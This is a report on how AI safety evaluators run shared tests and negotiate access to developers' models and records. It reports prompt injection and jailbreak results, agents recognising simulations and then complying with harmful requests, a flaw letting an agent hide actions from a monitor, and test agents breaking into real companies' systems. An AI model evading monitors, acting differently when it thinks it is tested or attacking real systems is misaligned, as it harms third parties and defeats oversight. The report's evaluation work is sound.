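In the first trial, the teams also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, to see how often the model would invent an answer. Scores ranged from 73.3 out of 100 for the UK to 82.7 for the United States. This time the gap came from the teams' instructions to the model rather than from a mistake. The American team, now part of the US government's AI testing centre (CAISI), had spent time refining its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. The other two teams had given basic instructions, so their scores did not measure how well the model could do with that help.

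In the second exercise, the members checked whether a model's safeguards hold when someone makes the same request in another language. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. Some gaps within those averages were larger. Against one model, hidden or conflicting instructions in the prompt succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

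Many prompts in that exercise were written as if by a user with bad intentions, so the results concern misuse more than accidents. The agent test came closer to covering accidents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task, all involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. In the first, the user asked for something harmful. In the second, the user made an ordinary request, but the agent encountered a prompt injection while carrying it out. In the third, the user made an ordinary request that was vague or carried a risk they had not noticed, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

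Agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The two models' best results in any language were about 57% and 35%. Pass rates reached 60 to 70% in a few narrower categories, compared with about 99% for the best results in the earlier conversational test. The organisers took this as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe, but warned that the two exercises differed in their models, topics and amounts of data. They also warned that 156 tasks were too few for firm conclusions and that they had run each combination of model and language only once.

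A 40% pass rate also does not mean that the agents did harm in the other 60% of cases, because for the vague or risky requests, the testers also failed agents that refused an ordinary task or could not operate the tool. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that cannot use the email program leaks nothing, but it lowers the pass rate just as a leak does. Part of the drop from 99% therefore comes from harmless failures, and the overall figures do not show how much.

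Since then, the Network has concentrated on written guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of a members' meeting in Seoul, announces the first guide and plans for work on agents but does not mention a fourth joint exercise.

### Hazard, scenarios and settings

Suppose several partners want to know how often an office assistant, an agent that handles email, sends private information to the wrong person. The user writes "Send Maria her payslip", and the address book contains two Marias. The safe response is to ask which one. (The agent test included tasks of this type.)

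The partners first have to define the hazard narrowly enough that people at different sites would classify the same event the same way. "Leaking private information" is too broad. During the agent test, it was unclear whether sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it was acceptable. Differences in law can also make classification inconsistent. One prompt in the multilingual test was meant to get the model to breach copyright by copying a T. S. Eliot poem. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so copying it was legal there. For the payslip, the partners would have to decide beforehand whether sending it to the wrong person inside the company counts as a leak, and whether an unsent draft does.

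Each scenario also needs an environment where the agent can act, with an address book, a mail program and files. Testers usually simulate these, and a fault in the simulation can look like a fault in the agent. In the agent test, a simulated search tool for the software site GitHub did not accept a common search format that works on the real site, and the agents often used that format anyway. Translators also sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, so an agent could look for a person who was not in the tool. In the hacking part, bugs affected 13 to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, but the bugs may have lowered their scores.

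Next, the partners fix the model version, the prompts, the tools and the settings. A product name is not enough to identify a model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES's first guide for third-party evaluators, points out that different hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities. One host may accept shorter documents, for instance, or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The output also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Even at zero, the answers can vary because of how the host's computers group requests. The guide therefore recommends recording the host, the model version, the version of the test code and every setting, and noting whether the model's safeguards were on.

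According to the guide, grading should always be the same, but prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find out the most each can do. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could hack a bank should use the prompts that help it perform best. For the payslip, the partners want to know what happens when a busy person types an ordinary request, so every site should use the same realistic wording.

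If the partners do refine the prompts, they should not use the scenarios that produce the final score, or they will fit the prompts to the test. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the items and keeping the rest unseen until the end. With 1,000 payslip scenarios, that would leave only 200 to 300 for the final score, which may be too few. Partners who tune very little can keep far more for the final test.

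The guide mainly covers automated capability tests. It leaves propensity tests and the special problems of agents to other documents, so partners who study accidents still have to work out much of the method themselves.

### Human and AI graders

Each run needs a grader to decide whether it passed. In mathematics, a program can compare the answer with the correct one. In the payslip example, a program can check whether a message went to the wrong address, but it cannot easily judge a message that went to the right Maria and quoted her colleague's salary. People take a long time to read thousands of such records, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them.

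In the multilingual test, the AI grader and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common cause was a response that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the grader often accepted. Agents were harder to grade, and UK AISI reports average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28% for the two AI graders in the agent test. Both graders were more lenient than people in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, they treated a user's request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless.

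In safety tests, the simple rate at which an AI grader disagrees with human reviewers can be misleading, as Japan's detailed results show. Human reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 responses unacceptable. The AI grader missed 40 of these and raised no false alarms, so it agreed with the humans about acceptability in 90% of cases while missing about half of the bad responses. It missed 19 of the other model's 30 unacceptable responses. A report on an AI grader should give the share of real failures it misses, because a grader that passed everything would also score well on agreement if failures were rare.

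Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Vij and colleagues found that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same response again. French and English annotators reached different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection because only one thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. The annotators in that exercise could also see the AI grader's verdict, which may have influenced them. For the agent test, the organisers kept the grader's verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

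A practical approach is for the AI grader to assess every response while people check all the failures it reports and a random sample of the passes. In the Japanese example, the grader passed 359 responses, of which 40 were bad. A random sample of 50 passes would have contained five or six bad ones on average, enough to expose the problem. Checking only the reported failures would have missed it, because the grader was right about all of them.

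### Running the test at several sites

Even with identical settings, an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the hacking part of the agent test, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks in the Intercode benchmark, succeeding on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. Two sites that each ran those tasks once would have got different results even if they used the same method. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so about five attempts per task may be a sensible starting point for a similar test.

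Before the partners look for a cause, they should check whether chance could explain a difference. Suppose two sites each run 200 payslip scenarios, and the assistant passes 40% at one and 48% at the other. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049.

The gap of 0.08 is about 1.6 standard errors. If the true pass rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, so the sites cannot conclude that anything differs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size with the usual 5% significance test, each site would need

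*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.08² ≈ 600 scenarios.

The same reasoning applies to the agent test. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the organisers put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

This calculation treats the two sets of scenarios as unrelated. If both sites used the same 200 scenarios, they can learn more by comparing the results for each scenario. The assistant passed 80 at the first site and 96 at the second, a difference of 16. If it passed 60 scenarios only at the second site and 44 only at the first, the difference would be 16/√104, or about 1.6 standard errors, and could still be chance. If it passed 20 only at the second site and 4 only at the first, the difference would be 16/√24, or about 3.3 standard errors, and the partners should look for a difference in method.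 Both cases have the same overall scores, so the sites need to exchange the result of every scenario.

To find the cause, the partners read each other's logs, as the three institutes did in 2024. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that members agreed on all the prompts for the hacking tests before the second exercise began, which shortened the later review. The partners should also agree beforehand on what would justify a rerun. Otherwise, only partners with surprising scores will look for errors, and the results will converge on what people expected.

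The last step is to report the results. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agreed that evaluators should describe each test separately, give their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, include estimates of uncertainty and state the main findings in plain language. They had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be. An inconsistency in how the agent test was reported is a reason to make it fairly strict. In the full report, higher temperatures lowered the success rate of "Model E" and made little difference to "Model F", but in UK AISI's online summary the two models are swapped. A template that drew its figures directly from the logs would make such errors less likely.

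### Pooling runs without a failure

Pooling lets the partners make stronger claims about rare failures. As in the triage example, *n* runs without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A partner with 6,000 clean runs can therefore claim a rate below about 1 in 2,000. Five such partners can pool their 30,000 runs and claim a rate below about 1 in 10,000.

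The pooled figure holds only if the runs are comparable and independent. If the developer updated the assistant before the fifth partner began, that partner tested a different product. The other four have 24,000 runs between them, enough to claim a rate below 1 in 8,000.

Partners can easily overlook that repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent. Suppose each of the five partners runs the same 600 scenarios ten times. Together they will have 30,000 runs but only 600 situations. If the assistant always behaves the same way in a given situation, the repeats add no information. Even if they see no failures, the partners can claim only that the assistant fails in fewer than 1 in 200 situations of this kind. For rare failures, writing new scenarios is therefore more useful than repeating old ones.

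The partners still need some scenarios in common to check that their methods agree. Each of five partners could run 1,000 shared scenarios and 5,000 of its own, once each. Together they would cover 26,000 different situations, and if they found no failures, the results would support a failure rate below about 1 in 8,700. The partners would lose a little precision, but they could tell whether one site was using the wrong settings.

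The calculation also depends on how many failures the grader misses. If it misses half, as the AI grader did with one model's answers in Japanese, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. 30,000 runs with no detected failures then support only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. Partners who have agreed on a maximum acceptable failure rate need to measure the grader's miss rate before they decide how many runs to pay for.

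### Recognised tests and leaked questions

All of this assumes the assistant does not recognise the test and change its behaviour. In the English tasks of the agent test, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases with one model and five with the other in which the agent appeared to know it was in a simulation. One agent complied with a request to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly.

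Recognition can make a result too optimistic, but in the social security example the result may be too pessimistic, because an agent that thinks nothing is real has less reason to refuse. The partners therefore can't correct for recognition by lowering every score. They also can't rely on the model to mention it because, as NAAIMES notes, a model may recognise a test without saying so, and researchers are still working on ways to measure this.

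More realistic tools would help. The partners could also run each payslip scenario in two versions, one with an obvious clue such as the address "test@example.com" and one with an address that looks real. If the pass rates differ, the clue is affecting behaviour, but if they don't, the model may still have noticed another clue. Organisations that already use the assistant could provide better evidence by counting how often it writes to the wrong person in daily work. A large gap between that rate and the test result would be a reason to distrust the test, whatever the cause.

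Leaked questions are a second reason a good score may mean little. A model trained on the test scenarios may pass them without being safer elsewhere. This is a particular problem for the joint exercises because they have relied heavily on public benchmarks, and Singapore published the prompts from the multilingual test with its testing software. An agent with internet access can also look up answers during a test, and agents sometimes find solution files testers left in the environment.

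Publishing scenarios is still useful because other researchers can't repeat a test they have never seen. The partners could publish some scenarios and keep the rest secret, replacing the secret ones regularly. Comparing results on the two sets would also help them detect leaks. If the assistant passes 95% of the published payslip scenarios but only 70% of equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned the published ones. The secret scenarios are harder to protect when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the questions have to pass through them. The agreement should forbid the developer from keeping those questions or training on them.

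### Common tests and common blind spots

A more basic objection is that a common test gives every partner the same blind spots. If the test doesn't include an address book with two Marias, five institutes will all miss an assistant's tendency to message the wrong one, and their agreement that it is safe will look like strong evidence. Developers may also adapt their models to the known test and neglect hazards it leaves out.

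The first trial partly supports the objection. The three teams noticed the problem with Singapore's settings because the other two had written their own code. If all three had shared Singapore's code, they would probably have agreed on a score near 90% and seen no reason to investigate. Since then, the Network has moved towards common software and prompts, which saves time but removes some of these accidental checks. To keep such a check, one partner could write its own version of the test from the agreed description and run a sample of the scenarios. If its results match, the shared code is probably sound.

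OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different approach in summer 2025. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) argued that this would expose models to new and challenging scenarios. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which covered tendencies such as flattering the user, trying to avoid being shut down and helping with misuse, as well as the ability to undermine safety tests.

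According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models. It saw more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when some conflicted, but did less well at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In tests for scheming, meaning a model covertly pursuing its own goals, the Claude models did especially well or especially badly depending on the test.

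The exchange gave each company an outside view of its models from people who build similar ones. But the two sets of tests shared no questions or grading, so nobody could use the results to rank the companies' models. Press accounts disagreed on the main findings. VentureBeat listed Claude 4 among the models that resist jailbreaks, while PYMNTS reported jailbreak resistance as one of its weaker areas. Both companies had also relaxed some of the safeguards that normally surround their models, so the findings do not describe the products their customers had. By the time the results appeared, both had released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It is unclear whether they have repeated the exercise.

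A joint scheme can combine the two approaches by adding each partner's own tests to a common core. The agent test already did this on a small scale. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, France tried different instructions for the AI grader, and South Korea varied the models' temperature and size. Australia also brought in university researchers and security specialists, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

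For the office assistant, the partners would use the common core to check whether their results agree, and each would spend part of its budget looking for failures that the core does not cover. If one partner finds that the assistant also confuses two people with the same surname in a group calendar, the others can run that scenario on their own systems. If the failure occurs there too, the scenario belongs in the next version of the core.

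## What evaluators may see and publish

A shared test can show how often an AI office assistant sends a payslip to the wrong employee with the same first name. An evaluator may need the developer's training records to find out why, and it needs the right to publish before it can warn other companies that use the assistant. Both depend on the access agreement, the contract that sets what an evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may report.

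### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a developer can grant an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They define three levels, AL1 to AL3, by how much access and information the evaluator gets. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, so the levels need some adapting for accidents.

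AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. It also learns basic facts such as which tools the model can use and its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. With this access, the evaluator can measure how often the assistant picks the wrong Maria in scenarios the evaluator has thought of, and the written reasoning may show whether the assistant noticed that there were two. The evaluator cannot tell whether training encouraged the mistake, or rule out a rare trigger that nobody thought to test.

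Developers sometimes also give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This version is useful for measuring how much a model could help a criminal, but it can mislead evaluators about accidents because customers never use it.

AL2 adds a partial view of the model's workings, which makes rare mistakes much easier to measure. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. Suppose the assistant would choose the wrong address once in 1,000 runs. A tester who ran the scenario 1,000 times would still have a 37% chance of seeing no mistake, since 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37. A tester who can read log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities, would need only one run to find a value of about −6.9 for the wrong address, which is a probability of *e*<sup>−6.9</sup>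 ≈ 0.001. This works only if the mistake depends on a single choice. If an agent goes wrong after forty steps that each depend on the last, the tester still needs many runs.

Evaluators at AL2 also receive more information, including the methods and sample sizes of the developer's own tests and the performance figures for its safety filters. They can therefore judge both whether the model would send a payslip to the wrong person and whether a filter would catch it.

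With AL3, or white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and change the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers have built tools that search these numbers for concepts such as lying. Similar tools might show whether the assistant overlooked the second Maria or noticed her and went ahead anyway, two faults that probably need different fixes. They might also show whether a model takes a scenario to be a test without saying so. Since AL3 includes details of the training data, the evaluator could also check whether any training examples showed the assistant asking a question before acting.

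The European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when a release depends on the result. This rule suits tests of capability better than tests for accidental harm, because a minor update can change how an assistant handles a vague request without making it more capable. A hospital would do better to set the access level by how much harm a mistake could do.

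More access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. For example, an outsider may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues expect that developers can control most of this risk if they keep the model on their own servers, let evaluators work on site or through a restricted interface, and log what the evaluators do.

Time limits how much evaluators can do with whatever else a developer provides. The code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. A developer that hands over thousands of pages but allows only five days for the evaluation therefore discloses less than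 it seems to. If an evaluation takes a long time, however, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the evaluator with results for an outdated version.

Even AL3 leaves out two kinds of evidence about accidents: records of what the system did for real customers, which can contain failures no tester imagined, and evidence of how the company makes decisions. An evaluator with full access to the vision software in Uber's self-driving car would not have learned why engineers had switched off the emergency brake. Finding that out requires talking to the engineers or reading their messages, and the main attraction of placing evaluators inside a company is that they may be able to do both.

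### The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had such access at Anthropic. OpenAI's first phase followed in November. The table gives METR's terms at Anthropic. Where OpenAI's four assessors have different terms, it also gives those, mostly from Apollo Research, which published the most detail.

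| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR with the most access; SecureBio, Faculty and others with less | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Task | METR assesses risks, incidents and company practices | Each assessor has its own defined task |
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and internal systems roughly like those of the risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, depending on the task; no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
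| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | For Apollo, whatever OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | For Apollo, pre-approved staff; if others approach it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
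| Publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories only | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosing limits | METR may publicly dispute redactions without revealing the text | Apollo may explain how redactions and missing confirmations affect its conclusions |

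Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and may publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Anthropic said in October that its other partnerships were at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights. These include its partnership with Faculty, although the September announcement had described access comparable to an employee's.

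METR's access still has gaps for anyone who studies accidents. Without customer data, METR can examine what Claude does inside Anthropic but cannot use the company's records to see what Claude did in a hospital. Anthropic has good reason to withhold those records, which may contain patients' details, and a joint scheme could get the same evidence from the hospitals. Excluding legally privileged information could matter more after an accident, because a company whose lawyers lead the internal inquiry may be able to claim privilege for some of what they find.

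UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. Anthropic's programme is voluntary, however, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The number of examiners also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents.

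A small team can still find serious faults. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research tested the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. They found weaknesses including a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. Krell's objection applies to what such a team doesn't report, because if six people find nothing wrong in an area, readers need to know whether they had time to look there.

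### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi said this looked a lot like contract work.

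He also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For accidents, this may be the most serious omission. No assessor would be looking for a decision like the one to switch off Uber's brake, so they could find it only by chance.

The limits on contact with staff make such a chance discovery less likely. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She saw interviews as a way to find blind spots, and called the lack of access to Slack another glaring omission. The dispute is partly about Altman's phrase "employee-like access", because an employee who could speak only to selected colleagues and could not read the company's messages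 would struggle to do most jobs.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, wrote that the assessors get "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of resources that partly supports her claim, since it includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

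Both descriptions can be accurate. An assessor with access to a model's training data can answer technical questions that an ordinary employee could not, but may never hear that a team ignored a warning. OpenAI's terms suit a precise question about a model, while Anthropic's terms for METR suit an open-ended search for problems. OpenAI called its agreements a first phase and plans a longer assessment by Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027. That assessment should help show whether the September promise still holds.

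### Who controls the report

The companies first asked for more control over publication than they later accepted. In September Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

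Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. A week after that date, Anthropic announced METR's terms.

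Giving a company the right to approve new evaluators' reports has a practical justification, since a team that doesn't yet know the company may misread what it sees or accidentally reveal a secret. But a right to correct errors and remove secrets would deal with both problems. A right of approval also lets the company stop a report it dislikes, and readers may never learn that the report existed.

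Good terms may not be enough, because evaluators can censor themselves. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood said that no other change had removed anything important to their conclusions. But they also said that they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about that risk.

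METR has still published unfavourable verdicts. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing. METR published a review of the August risk report's misalignment section on 20 October and a review of its automated-research section on 5 November. NPR reports that the November findings, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, worried people in the field. METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports long before it had staff inside the company, so the new reviews alone do not show what the embedded access added. Apollo's two reports will be an early test of OpenAI's terms.

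### What employees can safely tell an evaluator

Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal confirmation that the point is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so.

The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, and assessors would want to check a serious claim anyway. But some facts exist only in people's memories. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager dismissed a warning in an unrecorded meeting. Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm this before publishing it, and the request may reveal who told Apollo. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal, but even a vague description of the subject could point to the few people who attended.

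Employees will consider that risk with the three dismissals at OpenAI in mind. The company said the researchers had broken its information rules, but two of them blamed their contact with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

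Outsiders cannot tell which account of the dismissals is right without seeing the messages in question. Either way, staff need to know beforehand what they may tell an evaluator. If a manager objects later, an employee can cite Anthropic's guidance to treat METR's team like colleagues. Written protection against retaliation, which the evaluators also demanded in their September letter, would give staff more security. It should cover people who share too much in good faith, since an engineer who fears losing her job over a misjudged detail will probably say nothing.

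### Why evaluators want to disclose what they could not see

A finding such as "We found no case in which an agent deleted files without permission" is reassuring if the evaluator read all the logs, but it means much less if the developer withheld the logs from its largest training run. Readers can tell the difference only if the evaluator may say what was missing. Reporting the gap usually reveals no secrets, because the evaluator can name the type of record without describing its contents. The right to report gaps also gives the developer a reason to share more records, since any refusal will appear in the report.

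METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions independently when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could redact sensitive information. There was a strong justification for secrecy in this case, because details of how to evade the monitor could help someone evade it. But disclosing how many passages OpenAI had cut would not have helped anyone do that. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

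An evaluator can say more about redacted text if it has read the original. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted version and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public evidence behind its work on the February risk report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of METR's criticism therefore know it had seen the hidden passages. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

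If the developer withholds an entire document, the evaluator cannot vouch for it and can only report that it asked for it. A report should list redacted and withheld material separately, because a long list of harmless redactions may look worse than one missing document that would have changed the verdict.

### Testing without full disclosure

Some technical methods let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing everything. One uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can run a program without letting even the machine's owner read the data. Both sides check the program, then the developer loads its model and the evaluator loads secret payslip scenarios. Only the agreed scores come out. The developer keeps its model private and never sees the scenarios, so it can't train on them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for analysing data without seeing it, has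 promoted enclaves for AI evaluation.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical alternative, let a developer prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. A developer could prove, for example, that a published score came from the same model its customers use. Charnock and colleagues judge that enclaves and proofs still need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate. Enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time.

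Both methods also need a question fixed in advance. An enclave could count how many of 10,000 records show the assistant writing to the wrong person. An investigator reading one of those records might notice an unexpected problem and follow it up, which nobody can program beforehand. The two methods therefore suit the repeated common test better than searching for unknown hazards or investigating an accident.

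Simpler precautions meet some of the same needs. In the test of OpenAI's monitor, the two researchers worked on site with OpenAI staff beside them and used company devices that never left the building. Other industries use accounts that expire automatically and reading rooms for sensitive documents. A developer can also answer a yes-or-no question about evidence it won't show. OpenAI once confirmed to METR this way that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a confirmation is easy to give, but the evaluator has to trust that it is true.

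An evaluator can sometimes find serious faults in the finished product. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which helped it understand the design. It later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and got past the protections about half the time. A team that had to report after its first look would have dismissed both flaws. The case concerns deliberate attacks, but testers looking for accidents also need time to see how seemingly harmless faults combine.

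### Judging an access agreement

Companies rarely publish these contracts in full, so readers often have to infer the terms from announcements and the evaluator's report. If a report doesn't mention one of the points below, it is safer to assume the weaker version.

| Contract term | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The evaluator may follow a finding beyond the original question | The developer fixes every question beforehand |
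| Model | The version that customers use, with its real settings and tools, as well as unreleased versions | Only a special version for testers |
| Information | Incident records and the developer's full test results | Summaries that the developer writes for the occasion |
| Time | At least 20 business days, with an extension if material arrives late | A few days before a fixed release date |
| Staff | Private conversations with anyone willing, and written protection against retaliation | Selected staff, or a company representative in the room |
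| Statements by staff | The evaluator may publish them with a second source, or if the developer does not answer by a deadline | The developer has to confirm every statement |
| Publication | A date fixed in advance, and no approval | The developer must consent |
| Redaction | Named categories, and an outsider who settles disputes | Anything the developer considers confidential |
| Gaps | The evaluator may list what it asked for and did not get | Confidentiality covers the refusals too |
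| Urgent danger | The evaluator may warn a regulator at once | The evaluator has to wait for the final report |
| Early end | The developer has to give its reasons publicly | The developer may withdraw access without notice |

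## Keeping a shared test from causing an accident

Testing an agent means letting it act, so the test itself can cause an accident. If the partners in the payslip test forget to disconnect the office assistant from the real mail system, the wrong Maria receives a real payslip. Tests of hacking skill are riskier because the testers tell the agent to break into something and often switch off the filters that would normally stop it. In such tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into the systems of companies that were not involved, and agents in a UK government test tried to deceive members of the public.

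### An open connection that neither company noticed

After the Hugging Face break-in, which had begun in a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that its model Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude entered the systems of real organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to retrieve a hidden piece of information from an invented company's network.

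Irregular, a security-testing contractor in Tel Aviv, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The false statement made the open connection more dangerous because it could lead a model to treat any real company it found as part of the exercise.

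In the first incident, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems ran it in the hour or so before the library removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude then entered more of that company's systems. In the third, a research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

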